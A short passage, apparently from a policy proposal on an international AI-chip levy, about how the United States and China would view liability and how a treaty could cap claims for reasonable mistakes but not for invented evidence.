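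The United States and China own many of the chips, so they would pay much of the levy and might also face the largest claims. They would refuse unlimited liability and worry that paying would be seen as admitting guilt. The treaty could specify that payment is not an admission of guilt and cap what a state owes for a reasonable mistake, but it should not cap what a state owes if it invented the evidence.
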